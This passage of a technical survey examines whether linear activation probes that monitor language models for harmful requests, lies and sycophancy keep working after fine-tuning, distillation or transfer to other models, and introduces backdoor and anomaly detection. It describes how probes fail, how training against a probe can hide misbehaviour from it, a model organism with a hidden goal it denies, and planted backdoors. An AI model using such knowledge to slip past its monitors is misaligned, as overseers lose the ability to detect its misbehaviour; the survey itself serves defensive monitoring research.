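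The paper's abstract says that this realignment repaired every stale probe that needed repair, which is accurate for the cells tested. Of 216 cells covering three updates, 105 had lost too little to need repair, and the other 111 all passed. The conclusion says only that staleness is "sometimes cheaply repairable" and recommends labelled retraining for probes that remain stale.

But a cell could pass by regaining half of its lost AUC. A probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.75 would count as repaired at 0.85, which may be far too weak to use. Most of the actual repairs seem to have been much better. The personal-information probes, originally at 0.855, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, and the harmful-request probes, originally at 0.951, returned to between 0.954 and 0.958. These are the best label-free results for each update. If they were chosen from several fitted matrices, a developer with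 no labels could not have made that choice.

The more cautious conclusion is better advice, because a developer without labelled texts can attempt the repair but can't tell whether it has worked. If training has erased the signal, a matrix can't restore it.

### Distilled and instruction-tuned successors

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested much heavier training and found almost no damage to the probes. The study used four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and two models trained from each. One was DeepSeek's distilled model, trained on about 800,000 samples produced with its reasoning model R1. The other was the original developer's instruction-tuned chat model. The probes came from the base models, so the study tested whether a probe keeps working after its own model is distilled from a teacher such as R1. It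 did not test whether a probe built for the teacher would work on the student.

Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, averaging the activations over the last eight tokens of each prompt. Each test used a type of prompt left out of training, such as questions with double meanings, together with the unsafe prompts that share its alarming words. The safety direction runs from the average activation of safe prompts to that of unsafe ones, and the angles in the table show how far it had rotated in each successor.

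| Base model | AUC on base model | Change on distilled model | Rotation | Change on instruction-tuned model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

The changes range from −0.011 to +0.027. The test is small, and for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B the data are consistent with a loss of about 0.045. But the probes also kept working on OR-Bench, a separate set of 1,319 harmless requests that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones, where the changes range from −0.015 to +0.053.

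Although the frozen probes' AUC stayed stable after the update, probes trained on the successors had higher AUCs in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. The successors' activations separated safe from unsafe prompts slightly better than the base models' did, and this offset the loss from using an old probe.

Tsatsos trained simple classifiers on the text alone to test whether the probes detect more than alarming words. The best of these, which counts short sequences of characters, had an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes. On OR-Bench it scored 0.640, and the probes' advantage ranged from 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.20 for the largest model. A probe that mostly responded to particular words might survive almost any update, since every version of the model has to represent those words. Survival on XSTest, where the probes clearly beat the text classifier, is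 better evidence that a more abstract signal persisted.

The thresholds held up much less well than the AUC. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench requests on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. A developer who kept that threshold would have had many more false alarms, even though the probes ranked the requests about as well as before. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Frozen probes still ranked prompts with an AUROC of 0.750 to 0.995, but in 49 of 72 tests they classified no more than 60% of prompts correctly at the old threshold.

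### How much does a rotation cost?

Simple geometry explains much of why a probe can stay almost as accurate after a direction rotates by 35°.

Suppose the activations for safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of equal size. Let σ be the spread of each cloud and d′σ the distance between their centres, so that d′ measures the separation in units of spread. A probe that points from one centre straight to the other gets the full separation, d′. Now turn the probe by an angle θ. Along the probe's new direction, the distance between the centres is only d′σ cos θ. The spread is still σ, because a round cloud is equally wide in every direction. So

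share of separation kept = (d′σ cos θ / σ) / d′ = cos θ

This is 0.96 at 17° and 0.82 at 35°. A frozen probe is affected in the same way as the turned one, because the training has rotated the clouds while the probe stayed fixed.

To turn separation into AUC, consider the difference between the scores of a random unsafe prompt and a random safe one. If the scores follow bell curves, this difference has an average of d′σ and a spread of √2 σ. AUC is the chance that it is positive:

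AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

The direction rotated most in Llama-3.1-8B's distilled successor, by 35.1°. A probe trained on that successor had an AUC of 0.930, which corresponds to a separation of about 2.09. Multiplying this separation by cos 35.1° gives 1.71, for a predicted AUC of 0.886 for the frozen probe. Its measured AUC was 0.897. By the same formula, the direction would have to rotate by about 69° before the AUC fell to 0.70, the level at which Duan counts a probe as unusable.

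Real activations don't form round clouds, so the formula is only a reference point. On the distilled models, the frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. One possible reason is that some of the rotation is movement at right angles to the probe's weights, which doesn't affect a linear probe. On the instruction-tuned models, two probes kept more than predicted and two kept less. The estimates are also imprecise, with margins of about 10 to 20 points for most models.

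Distillation also rotated directions unrelated to safety. Tsatsos built 38 of these in the same way, from labels such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and most rotated by similar amounts. A developer who measures a 30° rotation knows that the model changed, but still has to test the probe to find out whether it works.

### Why the two studies don't conflict

Duan found large drops in roughly half of the fine-tuned cells, while Tsatsos found none in eight successors, probably because they tested different probes. Both studies found little damage on XSTest. Duan's other probes did much worse, and Tsatsos didn't test anything like them. Tsatsos's results therefore show that one kind of probe can survive distillation, but give no reason to expect the same of a probe for personal information, let alone one for lies or sabotage.

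It doesn't even show how fine-tuning affects probes for harmful requests in general. Duan's probes for harmful requests used a different set of prompts, and at least half of their cells had large drops after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can therefore affect two probes with nearly the same purpose very differently.

The amount of training seems to matter less than one might expect, since distillation on 800,000 samples harmed the XSTest probes less than small LoRAs harmed other probes. The choice of layer also seems unlikely to explain the difference. Duan used six fixed layers, some of which a developer would probably avoid, while Tsatsos used the training data to pick the best layer. But when Tsatsos tried a simpler probe at every layer, the largest loss was only 0.030. Averaging over eight tokens rather than using only the last might make a probe more stable, but neither study tested this.

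The type of training isn't enough to predict how much a probe will degrade. In a preliminary run by Tsatsos, successors made by reinforcement learning alone had almost the same activations as their base models, and the probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002. But Ravulapalli and Chadha's probe lost 15 points of accuracy after its model was trained with reinforcement learning on code.

### When training changes what a model believes

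Lie detectors depend on whether the model represents a statement as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B using 800 true and 800 false statements. They then fine-tuned the model on 300 in-character answers for each of 30 characters, including Charles Darwin and the fictional computer HAL 9000. When playing Darwin, the model should claim that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light waves, as scientists of his time believed.

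The fine-tuning changed what the model said but barely changed the direction that probes learned. New probes trained on the fine-tuned models had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 to the frozen probe, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. False beliefs from each character's era still scored much closer to false than the true beliefs the character would have held.

Two other kinds of training changed the direction far more. Open Character Training, which trains the model to prefer in-character answers and then to describe itself as the character, gave a cosine of 0.40. Narrow training on bad medical advice, which produces emergent misalignment (harmful behaviour on unrelated topics), gave cosines of 0.35 to 0.58 on three models.

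The contrast with 0.97 is somewhat exaggerated because that figure comes from layer 30, while the other two methods' Llama results come from layer 56, where ordinary character fine-tuning gave 0.82. Cosines between separately trained probes can also make a change look worse than it is. Tsatsos found cosines of only 0.67 to 0.77 between the probes of base and distilled models, but those frozen probes still worked.

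Sturgeon and colleagues also separated changes in the probe's direction from changes in its scale. They measured how much closer to true the false beliefs of the model's character scored than other falsehoods, on a scale where ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones 1. After Open Character Training on Llama, the frozen probe gave a gap of 0.04 and a retrained one gave 0.20. When they kept the frozen probe's direction but reset the 0 and 1 using the new model's activations, the gap was 0.39. The old direction still distinguished the character's false beliefs from other falsehoods, and most of the apparent failure came from the outdated scale. Retraining changes both direction and scale, so the retrained probe's larger gap doesn't show that the old direction was at fault.

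A change in a truth probe's scores may also correctly reflect a change in the model's beliefs. After Llama was fine-tuned on bad medical advice, a new probe's scores for statements denying historical atrocities moved 0.29 of the way from false to true, and the frozen probe's scores moved 0.48. If the model has come to treat those claims as true, a probe for its beliefs should score them higher, but a developer who used real-world truth as the label would count this as a loss of accuracy. A lie detector's labels would also be out of date, because a model that repeats a falsehood it now believes isn't lying.

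The model's behaviour gives some support to this reading. When challenged, it defended 56% of the false claims it had just made, while the original model defended almost none. But it also defended many ordinary false statements whose probe scores had barely moved, so part of the effect may be a general tendency not to back down.

A developer can also cause drift by training the model against the probe. If training rewards low suspicion scores, the model can learn either to behave better or to represent the misbehaviour in a way the probe doesn't detect. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a frozen probe's score can fall while the unwanted behaviour persists. Such a fall is therefore poor evidence that the training has worked. The paper compares frozen probes with ones updated during training and ones retrained from scratch after each model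 update.

### Numerical noise

Activations also vary slightly when nobody has updated the model, because computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the number format and the batch size (how many requests a chip processes together). *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured the effect with 768 probes on three open models, using three number formats and batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16.

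The accuracy of probes on the prompt never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076% of individual verdicts flipped. In the most precise format, changing the batch size flipped none of 201,960 verdicts. The effect of fine-tuning in Duan's tests was far too large to be this kind of noise.

Probes on generated text were less consistent, because a tiny rounding difference can change one word and therefore the rest of the reply. In one common 16-bit format, changing the batch size made 25% of replies diverge by the twentieth token. Across all comparisons, 12.9% of verdicts at that token flipped where the text had diverged, but only 0.15% where it had stayed the same. Anyone comparing a probe before and after an update should therefore run both models on the same saved text. Otherwise, differences in the generated text will look like faults in the probe.

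Most of these flips did not show up in overall accuracy, because about as many made a verdict right as made one wrong. At the twentieth token, 2.76% of verdicts changed but accuracy moved by only 0.31 points. The probes classified film reviews and spam, which are fairly easy tasks. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, since they have to work at low false-positive rates on harder cases.

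### A simulated collapse

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report a much more alarming result in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained a classifier for toxic comments on a model's embeddings, which are activations scaled to a length of 1. A disturbance of size 0.02, which they describe as a rotation of about 1°, reduced the classifier's AUC from 0.85 to 0.50. They conclude that developers must retrain such classifiers after every update.

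However, Sahoo and colleagues simulated the drift by adding changes to the embeddings of an unchanged model, and they acknowledge in an appendix that real updates may behave differently. The simulated drift was also much larger than they say. Their formula adds random noise of 0.02 to each of an embedding's 896 numbers. The noise has a total length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding itself, so it turns a typical embedding by about 31°.

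That is close to the rotation Tsatsos measured after distillation, where the probes kept working. The two changes differ, because the simulated noise varies from text to text, while the distillation angle measures a shift in the averages of whole groups of texts. But the comparison shows that an angle is a poor measure of the damage.

Another simulation adds the same small vector to every embedding. This should raise or lower nearly all the scores by the same amount and leave their order almost intact, yet Sahoo and colleagues report that AUC also collapsed in this case. Until someone explains this, the paper is weak evidence about how much drift a classifier can tolerate.

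The paper's more useful finding is that the classifier's confidence stayed high after it stopped working. When the simulated drift had made the classifier no better than chance, its average confidence had fallen by only 14%, and 72% of its errors came with a confidence above 80%. A linear classifier computes its confidence from the size of the score, and drift can give a text a large score on the wrong side of the threshold. A developer therefore can't use confidence to tell whether a probe still works, and needs to test it on labelled examples.

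## Can a probe be moved to an unrelated model?

A frozen probe can still work after fine-tuning because the fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights and keeps much of the same coordinate system. A model from another company starts from different random weights, so the same position in its activations means something else.

Bakker and Louizos tested how much this matters on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Both have 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token, so a probe from one runs on the other without modification. On trivia questions, ordinary linear probes averaged an AUROC of about 0.97 on the models they came from, but only 0.48 when moved between these two. Individual trivia results for the moved probes ranged from 0.196 to 0.695. On a safety task, the moved probes averaged 0.497. These results are roughly what one would expect if the old weights point in a random direction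 in the new model, since by chance they will sometimes partly align with the signal and sometimes partly oppose it.

The coordinates are arbitrary because the training loss depends only on a model's outputs. Rotating all of a model's activations, and adjusting the weights that read and write them to match, would hardly change the outputs, so training does little to favour one orientation. McCann (2026) found that small transformers trained independently compute the same function in coordinates that differ by an essentially random rotation, and that a single fitted rotation removes the difference. Models from different companies also differ in design and training data, so a rotation can only approximately align their coordinates.

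Moving a probe therefore depends on finding something that both models share even though their coordinates differ. The best candidate is how a model arranges texts relative to one another. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* with FastText and Word2Vec, two older systems that each assign every word a list of numbers. For about 20,000 words, the average cosine similarity between a word's two lists was 0.01. When they described each word by its similarity to 300 shared anchor words, the average rose to 0.86, and a word's closest match in the other system was usually the same word.

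It is less clear how much of this arrangement different models share. After EPFL's Brbic Lab corrected for model width and depth, overall similarity between models for different kinds of data, such as video and text, no longer rose systematically with scale. But which items were close neighbours still overlapped significantly between models.

### Angles to shared anchors

A relative representation describes a text by its angles to a fixed set of anchor texts. Let x be the model's activations for the text and a₁ to aₖ its activations for k anchors. Then

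r(x) = (θ(x, a₁), θ(x, a₂), …, θ(x, aₖ))

θ(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (|u| |v|))

where |u| is the length of the list u. Every model produces k angles in the same order, however many activations it has, so a probe trained on these angles can run on any of them.

A two-dimensional example shows why a rotation doesn't change the angles. Suppose model B stores the same information as model A, but rotated by a quarter turn, so (p, q) becomes (−q, p).

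| Text | Activations in model A | Activations in model B | Angle to anchor 1 | Angle to anchor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | (5, 0) | (0, 5) | 0° | 90° |
| Anchor 2 | (0, 5) | (−5, 0) | 90° | 0° |
| Bad text | (4, 3) | (−3, 4) | 36.9° | 53.1° |
| Harmless text | (3, 4) | (−4, 3) | 53.1° | 36.9° |

An ordinary probe for model A with w = (1, −1) scores the bad text 4 − 3 = 1 and the harmless text 3 − 4 = −1. On model B it scores both texts −7 (−3 − 4 and −4 − 3), so it can't distinguish them. But the angles between the texts and the anchors are the same in both models. For example, the cosine of the angle between the bad text and anchor 1 is (4×5 + 3×0)/25 = 0.8 in model A and (−3×0 + 4×5)/25 = 0.8 in model B. A probe that subtracts the angle to anchor 1 from the angle to anchor 2 scores the bad text 16.3° and the harmless text −16.3° in either model.

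Reflecting or rescaling activations also preserves the angles between them, but adding an offset does not. If model B added 5 to both numbers of every activation, the two scores would become −1.5 and −12.3. The bad text would still score higher, but its score would be below a threshold of 0, so the probe would miss it.

Bakker and Louizos adapted this method for monitoring:

1. They choose 300 or 600 anchors from the training data for the task.
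2. They run the labelled training texts and the anchors through a source model, join the activations from all its layers into one long list per text, and train a linear probe on the angles.
3. They run the same anchors through the new model, without any labels.
4. For each text they want to monitor, they compute its angles to the anchors in the new model and apply the frozen probe.

Joining the layers removes the need to work out which layers correspond between models. For Llama-3.1-8B the joined list has 131,072 numbers, but the probe receives only the 300 or 600 angles. If the developer has several labelled source models, they can test each one's probe on the others and use the most reliable probe.

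### How much accuracy the angle method keeps

Bakker and Louizos measured how much of a probe's advantage over guessing survives the move:

share kept = (AUROC on the new model − 0.5) / (AUROC of a probe trained on the new model − 0.5)

The table gives averages over six models for trivia and safety, and over four for mathematics. In each case, the most reliable source probe was moved.

| What the probe predicts | AUROC, trained on the new model | AUROC, moved from another model | Share kept |
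|---|---|---|---|
| Which trivia answer the model will choose | 0.995–1.000 | 0.994 | 99.1% |
| Which trivia answer is correct | 0.937 | 0.896 | 90.7% |
| Whether a safety classifier will call the model's reply unsafe | 0.912 | 0.850 | 85.0% |
| Whether the model's maths solution will be correct, after 128 tokens | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88.1% |

The maths result is impressive because an ordinary single-layer probe trained on the new model did no better (0.779). But the AUROC understates the loss of recall. At a 10% false-positive rate, angle-based probes trained on the new model identified 49% of the solutions that would turn out correct, while moved probes identified 39%.

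The averages also include some complete failures. On a two-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, probes from the five other models averaged 0.464 on Llama-3.2-3B, even though a probe trained on that model worked well. Llama-3.2-3B was the worst at answering the questions (55.8% correct). Across 36 combinations of model and question set, probes for the correct answer transferred better to models that answered more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In a separate test, a probe from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.948 on one with 70 billion, almost as high as the larger model's own probe, but the larger model's probe scored 0.505 on the smaller model.

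Maths probes from the other models scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself scored 0.787. A linear probe could therefore read the information in GPT-OSS, so the transfer failed because the other models' decision rule didn't fit, not because the target was weak. Bakker and Louizos suggest that GPT-OSS's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the model's parts for each token, may have contributed. Yet probes for the correct trivia answer transferred to the same model with an AUROC of 0.944, so a developer can't conclude from one probe that two models are compatible in general. Detecting such a failure requires labelled examples from the new model, which transfer was meant to avoid.

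Safety probes also gave varied results when moved to models outside the original six. On conversations from the Toxic-chat dataset, they scored 0.876 on OLMo-3-7B, 0.726 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.669 on GPT-OSS. Scores on BeaverTails, the other safety dataset, were lower still for Gemma and GPT-OSS, but these scores are very rough because only 1.0% to 4.8% of the newer models' replies were unsafe, or about 2 to 10 in a test set of 200.

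### Do angles help after an update?

Bakker and Louizos also tested whether angle-based probes degrade less when a developer updates the same model. They trained probes on XSTest, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. On the 7B model, ordinary probes lost 0.048 to 0.081 AUROC, while angle-based probes lost 0.001 to 0.012. On the 3B model, ordinary probes lost 0.080 to 0.098 and angle-based probes lost 0.033 to 0.042.

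This is a large improvement, but it may not come from the anchors. The angle-based probes combined six layers, while the ordinary probes used one layer at a time, and their figures are averages over the same six layers. When limited to one layer at a time, the angle-based probes lost 0.065 to 0.130 on Qwen2.5-7B, more than the ordinary probes did. The best version also compared the updated model's activations with anchor activations saved from the original model. Recomputing the anchors with the updated model should cancel out a rotation, but it made the six-layer probes worse in several cases. Combining layers therefore seems to matter more than correcting for rotation.

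The ordinary probes also lose more than Duan's results would suggest, since XSTest probes were the most durable in Duan's tests. A few badly damaged layers could explain part of the difference, because they would affect the averages that Bakker and Louizos report more than the medians that Duan reports.

### Rotating the probe

Orthogonal Procrustes is a method for finding the rotation that best lines up two sets of points. A developer can use it to rotate the old probe into the new model's coordinates. The first step is to run N unlabelled sentences through both models and subtract each model's average activations. Call the results a₁ to a_N in the old model and b₁ to b_N in the new one. The method finds the matrix R that minimises

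|R a₁ − b₁|² + … + |R a_N − b_N|²

on the condition that RᵀR = I, which allows R to rotate or reflect the activations but not to stretch them. The solution takes three steps:

M = b₁a₁ᵀ + … + b_N a_Nᵀ

M = U S Vᵀ

R = U Vᵀ

The second line is a singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a rotation or reflection (Vᵀ), a stretch (S) and another rotation or reflection (U). The third line leaves out the stretch. The new probe is then R w.

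In the two-dimensional example there is no offset to subtract, and the two anchors give

M = (0, 5)ᵀ(5, 0) + (−5, 0)ᵀ(0, 5)

which is a quarter turn multiplied by 25. Dropping the stretch of 25 leaves the quarter turn. It changes the probe's weights from (1, −1) to (1, 1), and the new probe gives the bad text −3 + 4 = 1 and the harmless text −4 + 3 = −1, exactly as in model A.

With real models, the match is only partial. If a developer fits the map on 600 sentences, it covers at most 599 of several thousand directions, and any part of the probe outside those directions is lost.

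In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) tested this on six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families. They fitted the rotations on 600 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and read the activations at the last token of the prompt, about 60% of the way through each model. Their best probe was the mean-shift probe, whose weights are the average activations on the bad texts minus the average on the harmless ones.

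| What the probe distinguishes | AUROC, trained on the new model | AUROC, moved | Share kept, first 12 model pairs | Share kept, 18 further pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and benign requests | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Unsafe and safe XSTest prompts | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Hard and easy maths problems | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| True and false statements (TruthfulQA) | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% | 86.6% |

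The AUROCs are from the first 12 pairs, which cover only Qwen and Gemma models. The other 18 pairs all involve Llama or OLMo and gave nearly the same shares, so the method isn't limited to two similar families.

Mean-shift probes moved better than probes trained by logistic regression, the usual method. On XSTest, the moved logistic probes scored 0.911, compared with 0.970 for mean-shift. At a 5% false-positive rate the gap was much wider: they caught 51% of unsafe prompts and the mean-shift probes caught 81%. (Mean-shift probes trained on the new model caught 86%.)

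The likely reason is that logistic regression uses any pattern that separates the training examples, including faint ones found only in the source model. More training data can make the moved probe less accurate. On TruthfulQA, Alpman and Altun increased the training set from 30 to 300 examples for a probe that was free to use faint directions. Its AUROC rose from 0.826 to 0.889 on the source model but fell from 0.719 to 0.625 after the move. A developer who picks the probe that does best on the source model may therefore pick one that works poorly after the move.

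### When the label depends on the model

The labels in that table describe the text. A request is harmful whichever model receives it, and a hard maths problem is hard for most models. Alpman and Altun also tested a label that depends on what the model does. They gave four models prompts in which the user favours an answer, and counted a model as sycophantic if it switched its answer to agree with the user. The AUROC of logistic probes fell from 0.82 on the models they were trained on to 0.62 on other models, and that of mean-shift probes fell from 0.78 to 0.71.

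The loss may occur because the rotation fails to carry the signal across or because the two models give in on different prompts. To separate these causes, Alpman and Altun left the source probe on its own model but scored it against the other model's behaviour. Any loss in this test must come from the models behaving differently, because the probe hasn't moved.

On prompts where the user's opinion went against both models' own answers, the mean-shift probes' score fell from 0.913 to 0.798, and 98% of this loss came from differences in behaviour. The two models behaved the same way on only 70% of these prompts, not far above chance. Across all 300 test prompts, differences in behaviour explained 31% of the mean-shift loss and 64% of the logistic loss. The exact split is uncertain because the data covers only 32 distinct claims.

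A better rotation can't remove the part of the loss that comes from differences in how the two models behave. If a probe has learned which prompts make Qwen give in, a perfect copy of it on Gemma will still detect those prompts, even if they don't make Gemma give in.

A sycophancy detector can also appear to transfer perfectly between models while measuring something other than sycophancy. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) describes activations by their cosine similarity to 300 anchors. Its sycophancy detector reached an AUROC of 1.00 on Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models that had supplied none of the detector's training data. But Kim and Han labelled the prompts, not the models' answers, so the detector recognises prompts from the sycophancy part of a benchmark rather than models giving in to the user. Across ten such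 properties, the average AUROC on these four families was 0.95. Scores were much lower on Gemma-2, at 0.79 for sycophancy and 0.56 for scientific reasoning.

The distinction between input and behaviour doesn't explain every result. A model's choice of trivia answer is behaviour, yet Bakker and Louizos's probes for it transferred almost perfectly. This may be because every model has to represent the option it is about to write just before answering, and different models do this in similar ways. A sycophancy probe can work by learning which claims its own model tends to give in on, without finding any such decision. If this explanation is right, a probe that detects an act the model is about to carry out may transfer much better than one that predicts the act from the circumstances.

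### Why a closer fit didn't help

A rotation is a crude way to match two models, so a more flexible map might move probes better. Alpman and Altun tested such maps with up to 20,000 sentences. The table shows how closely each map reproduced activations for sentences not used to fit it, and how well the mean-shift probes then worked across the four tasks.

| Map fitted on 20,000 sentences | Cosine similarity to the real activations | AUROC of moved probes |
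|---|---|---|
| Rotation (Procrustes) | 0.647 | 0.891 |
| Ridge regression | 0.802 | 0.870 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.805 | 0.875 |
| Rotation plus a neural network | 0.765 | 0.868 |
| Neural network alone | 0.792 | 0.849 |

Every alternative fits the activations better and moves the probes worse. Ridge regression is the easiest to explain. It fits an ordinary linear map but adds a penalty for large weights, which shrinks each direction of the input according to how much the activations vary along it:

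share of a direction kept = v / (v + λ)

where v is the variation and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 5, a direction with v = 100 keeps 95% of its size and one with v = 1 keeps only 17%. The fit hardly suffers, because the second direction contributed so little to the activations in the first place.

A probe may need those faint directions. On the SQuAD sentences, a quarter of the directions contained 97.3% of the variation, but the other three quarters held 20% of the TruthfulQA probes' squared weight and 40% of the maths probes'. Ridge regression shrank the faintest quarter about seven times as much as the strongest, so the moved probe depended too heavily on the strong directions. A rotation can't shrink one direction more than another, provided the fitted map covers both.

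Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, also found that a close fit did not make translated activations useful, this time in a harder task. They translated one small model's activations into another's coordinates with a cosine similarity of about 0.97, then inserted them to help the second model answer questions, but its answers did not improve.

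Changing the sentences used to fit the map helped more than changing the type of map. Fitting the rotation on at most 600 unlabelled texts from the same domain as the task gave an AUROC of 0.902, better than fitting it on 20,000 SQuAD sentences. If the developer doesn't know the domain, a mixture of prose, code, dialogue and several languages is a good substitute. For a probe tested on an unfamiliar set of prompt injections, switching from SQuAD to such a mixture raised AUROC from 0.781 to 0.887 with the same number of sentences. Averaging the moved probes from several model families also helped a little, for example raising the result on TruthfulQA from 0.808 to 0.821.

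### Angles and rotations compared

Alpman and Altun also ran Bakker and Louizos's method on all 30 pairs of models, with the same 600 SQuAD sentences as anchors.

| Method | Median AUROC, four tasks | Recall on XSTest at about 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, mean-shift probe | 0.878 | 81.1% |
| Rotation, logistic probe | 0.820 | 50.7% |
| Angles from all layers, mean-shift probe | 0.706 | 40.6% |
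| Angles from all layers, logistic probe | 0.712 | 6.2% |
| Cosines from one layer, logistic probe | 0.748 | 23.5% |

Rotation gives clearly better results with either type of probe. The angle-based probes had worked well on their own models (0.75 to 0.98, depending on the task), so a faulty copy of the method is unlikely to be the explanation. Part of the problem is that the size of activations at each layer differs between models, which changes how much each layer counts when all the layers are joined. Scaling every layer to the same length before joining them raised the logistic result from 0.712 to 0.735.

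But the comparison tested Bakker and Louizos's method under less favourable conditions than they had used. They took anchors from each task's training data and selected the most reliable of several source models, while the comparison used neutral sentences as anchors and averaged over all source models. Their method depends heavily on the anchors. When they moved a safety probe to both a new model and a new dataset, its AUROC was only 0.651 when the new texts were further from the anchors, and 0.796 in the opposite direction. The comparison therefore supports rotation for a developer who has only generic text, but it doesn't show which method is better when the anchors come from the right domain.

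Alpman and Altun's result also provides little evidence about monitoring what a model writes, because their probes read the end of the prompt, before the model has produced anything. Bakker and Louizos, by contrast, tested their safety probes on the model's replies.

### Lies in other model families

Lying is a more relevant test for detecting misbehaviour, and *Rift* reports surprisingly good transfer. The study used 48 neutral anchors and three small models from different families: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. Each model answered 24 factual questions honestly, then falsely as part of a role-play. A probe trained on one family and tested on another had a mean AUC of 0.933. The mean was still 0.821 when the test also replaced the role-play with a bluffing game.

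The role-play prompts were longer than the plain questions, so the probe might have been detecting length. To check, the study padded the honest prompts with filler until the lengths matched. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 remained strong, at 0.87 to 0.90. Transfer to and from Phi-3 fell sharply, in one direction from 0.96 to nearly 0, so the probe ranked almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. The padding itself may have caused this failure, because the filler had an unusually large effect on Phi-3's activations. Either way, the evidence for transfer between model families is secure only for Qwen and SmolLM2.

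Even that pair doesn't show that lying itself looks the same in both. The prompt told the model to deceive in every deceptive case and in no honest case. Although the role-play and the bluffing game use different words, a probe that detects the instruction to deceive would pass the test. That instruction is a property of the input, and other studies have found that input properties transfer well.

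### Misbehaviour that only one model has

A probe that detects harmful requests, prompt injections or dangerous topics will probably work on most new models after the developer resets its threshold on harmless traffic. Probes for truth transfer less well, and probes for a model's own tendencies may hardly transfer at all.

To train a probe for a hidden goal like the one in the Bird Labs organism, a developer needs activations from a model that has the goal and examples of when it acts on it. No other model steers enterprise users towards Bird Labs, so the developer can't get these from another model. A probe trained on another model could at best detect something more general, such as lying. If models represent lying in similar ways, such a probe could catch the organism's denials without having been trained on anything about Bird Labs. Neither Bakker and Louizos nor Alpman and Altun tested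 hidden goals or sabotage, and all the lies in *Rift* were ones the model was instructed to tell.

Retraining a probe on the original labelled texts, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did for nine models, is often simpler than moving one, and Alpman and Altun recommend it over their own method where possible. Moving a probe makes most sense when the texts are private, deleted or owned by someone else. Retraining doesn't help with habits peculiar to the new model either, because the original texts contain no examples of them.

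## What does backdoor detection show about specific and general detectors?

A backdoor is an extreme case of model-specific misbehaviour. If an attacker trains a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains an odd phrase, the phrase doesn't have that effect on other models, so their outputs can't provide examples of the fault. Researchers can still test detectors rigorously by planting a backdoor themselves, because they can then label every input correctly without giving the detector the trigger.

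A developer can use a model scanner to check whether a model contains a backdoor, for example before deploying a model downloaded from the internet. The scanner can find a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet, but it may not reveal which inputs to block. An input detector checks every input to see whether it has set off a backdoor, so it can't catch anything until the trigger appears in real traffic.

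The main designs differ in which of these questions they answer and in what the developer needs to have.

| Design | What it judges | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Whether the model is processing an input abnormally | The model's internals and some trusted inputs |
| Model diffing | What fine-tuning changed in a model | The fine-tuned model and its base model |
| Population-trained detector | Whether a model has a backdoor | Many other models, labelled clean or backdoored |
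| Generic activation probe | Whether an input will make the model misbehave | The model's activations and a few general questions |

### Learning one model's normal behaviour

Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag outputs that a model produces through unusual internal processes. The developer collects inputs on which the model is known to behave normally, records what happens inside the model, and flags new inputs that produce different internal activity. The developer doesn't need examples of misbehaviour or a guess about the trigger, but has to repeat the recording for each model.

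The research group EleutherAI tested the idea on "quirky" versions of Mistral 7B. These models answered as accurately as they could when a question came with one of a set of "Alice" names, but followed an unreliable rule of thumb when it came with a "Bob" name. EleutherAI trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice names, then tested whether they could pick out the Bob cases among hard questions with new names. The detectors couldn't succeed just by recognising a familiar name.

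The best detector that judged each input separately used the Mahalanobis distance:

distance² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the list of activations for the new input, μ is the average over the trusted inputs, and Σ records how much the trusted activations vary in each direction. Suppose they have a spread of 10 along one direction and 1 along another. An input that lies 5 units from the average along the first direction gets a distance of only 0.5, because trusted inputs often stray that far. Along the other direction, the same 5 units give a distance of 5.

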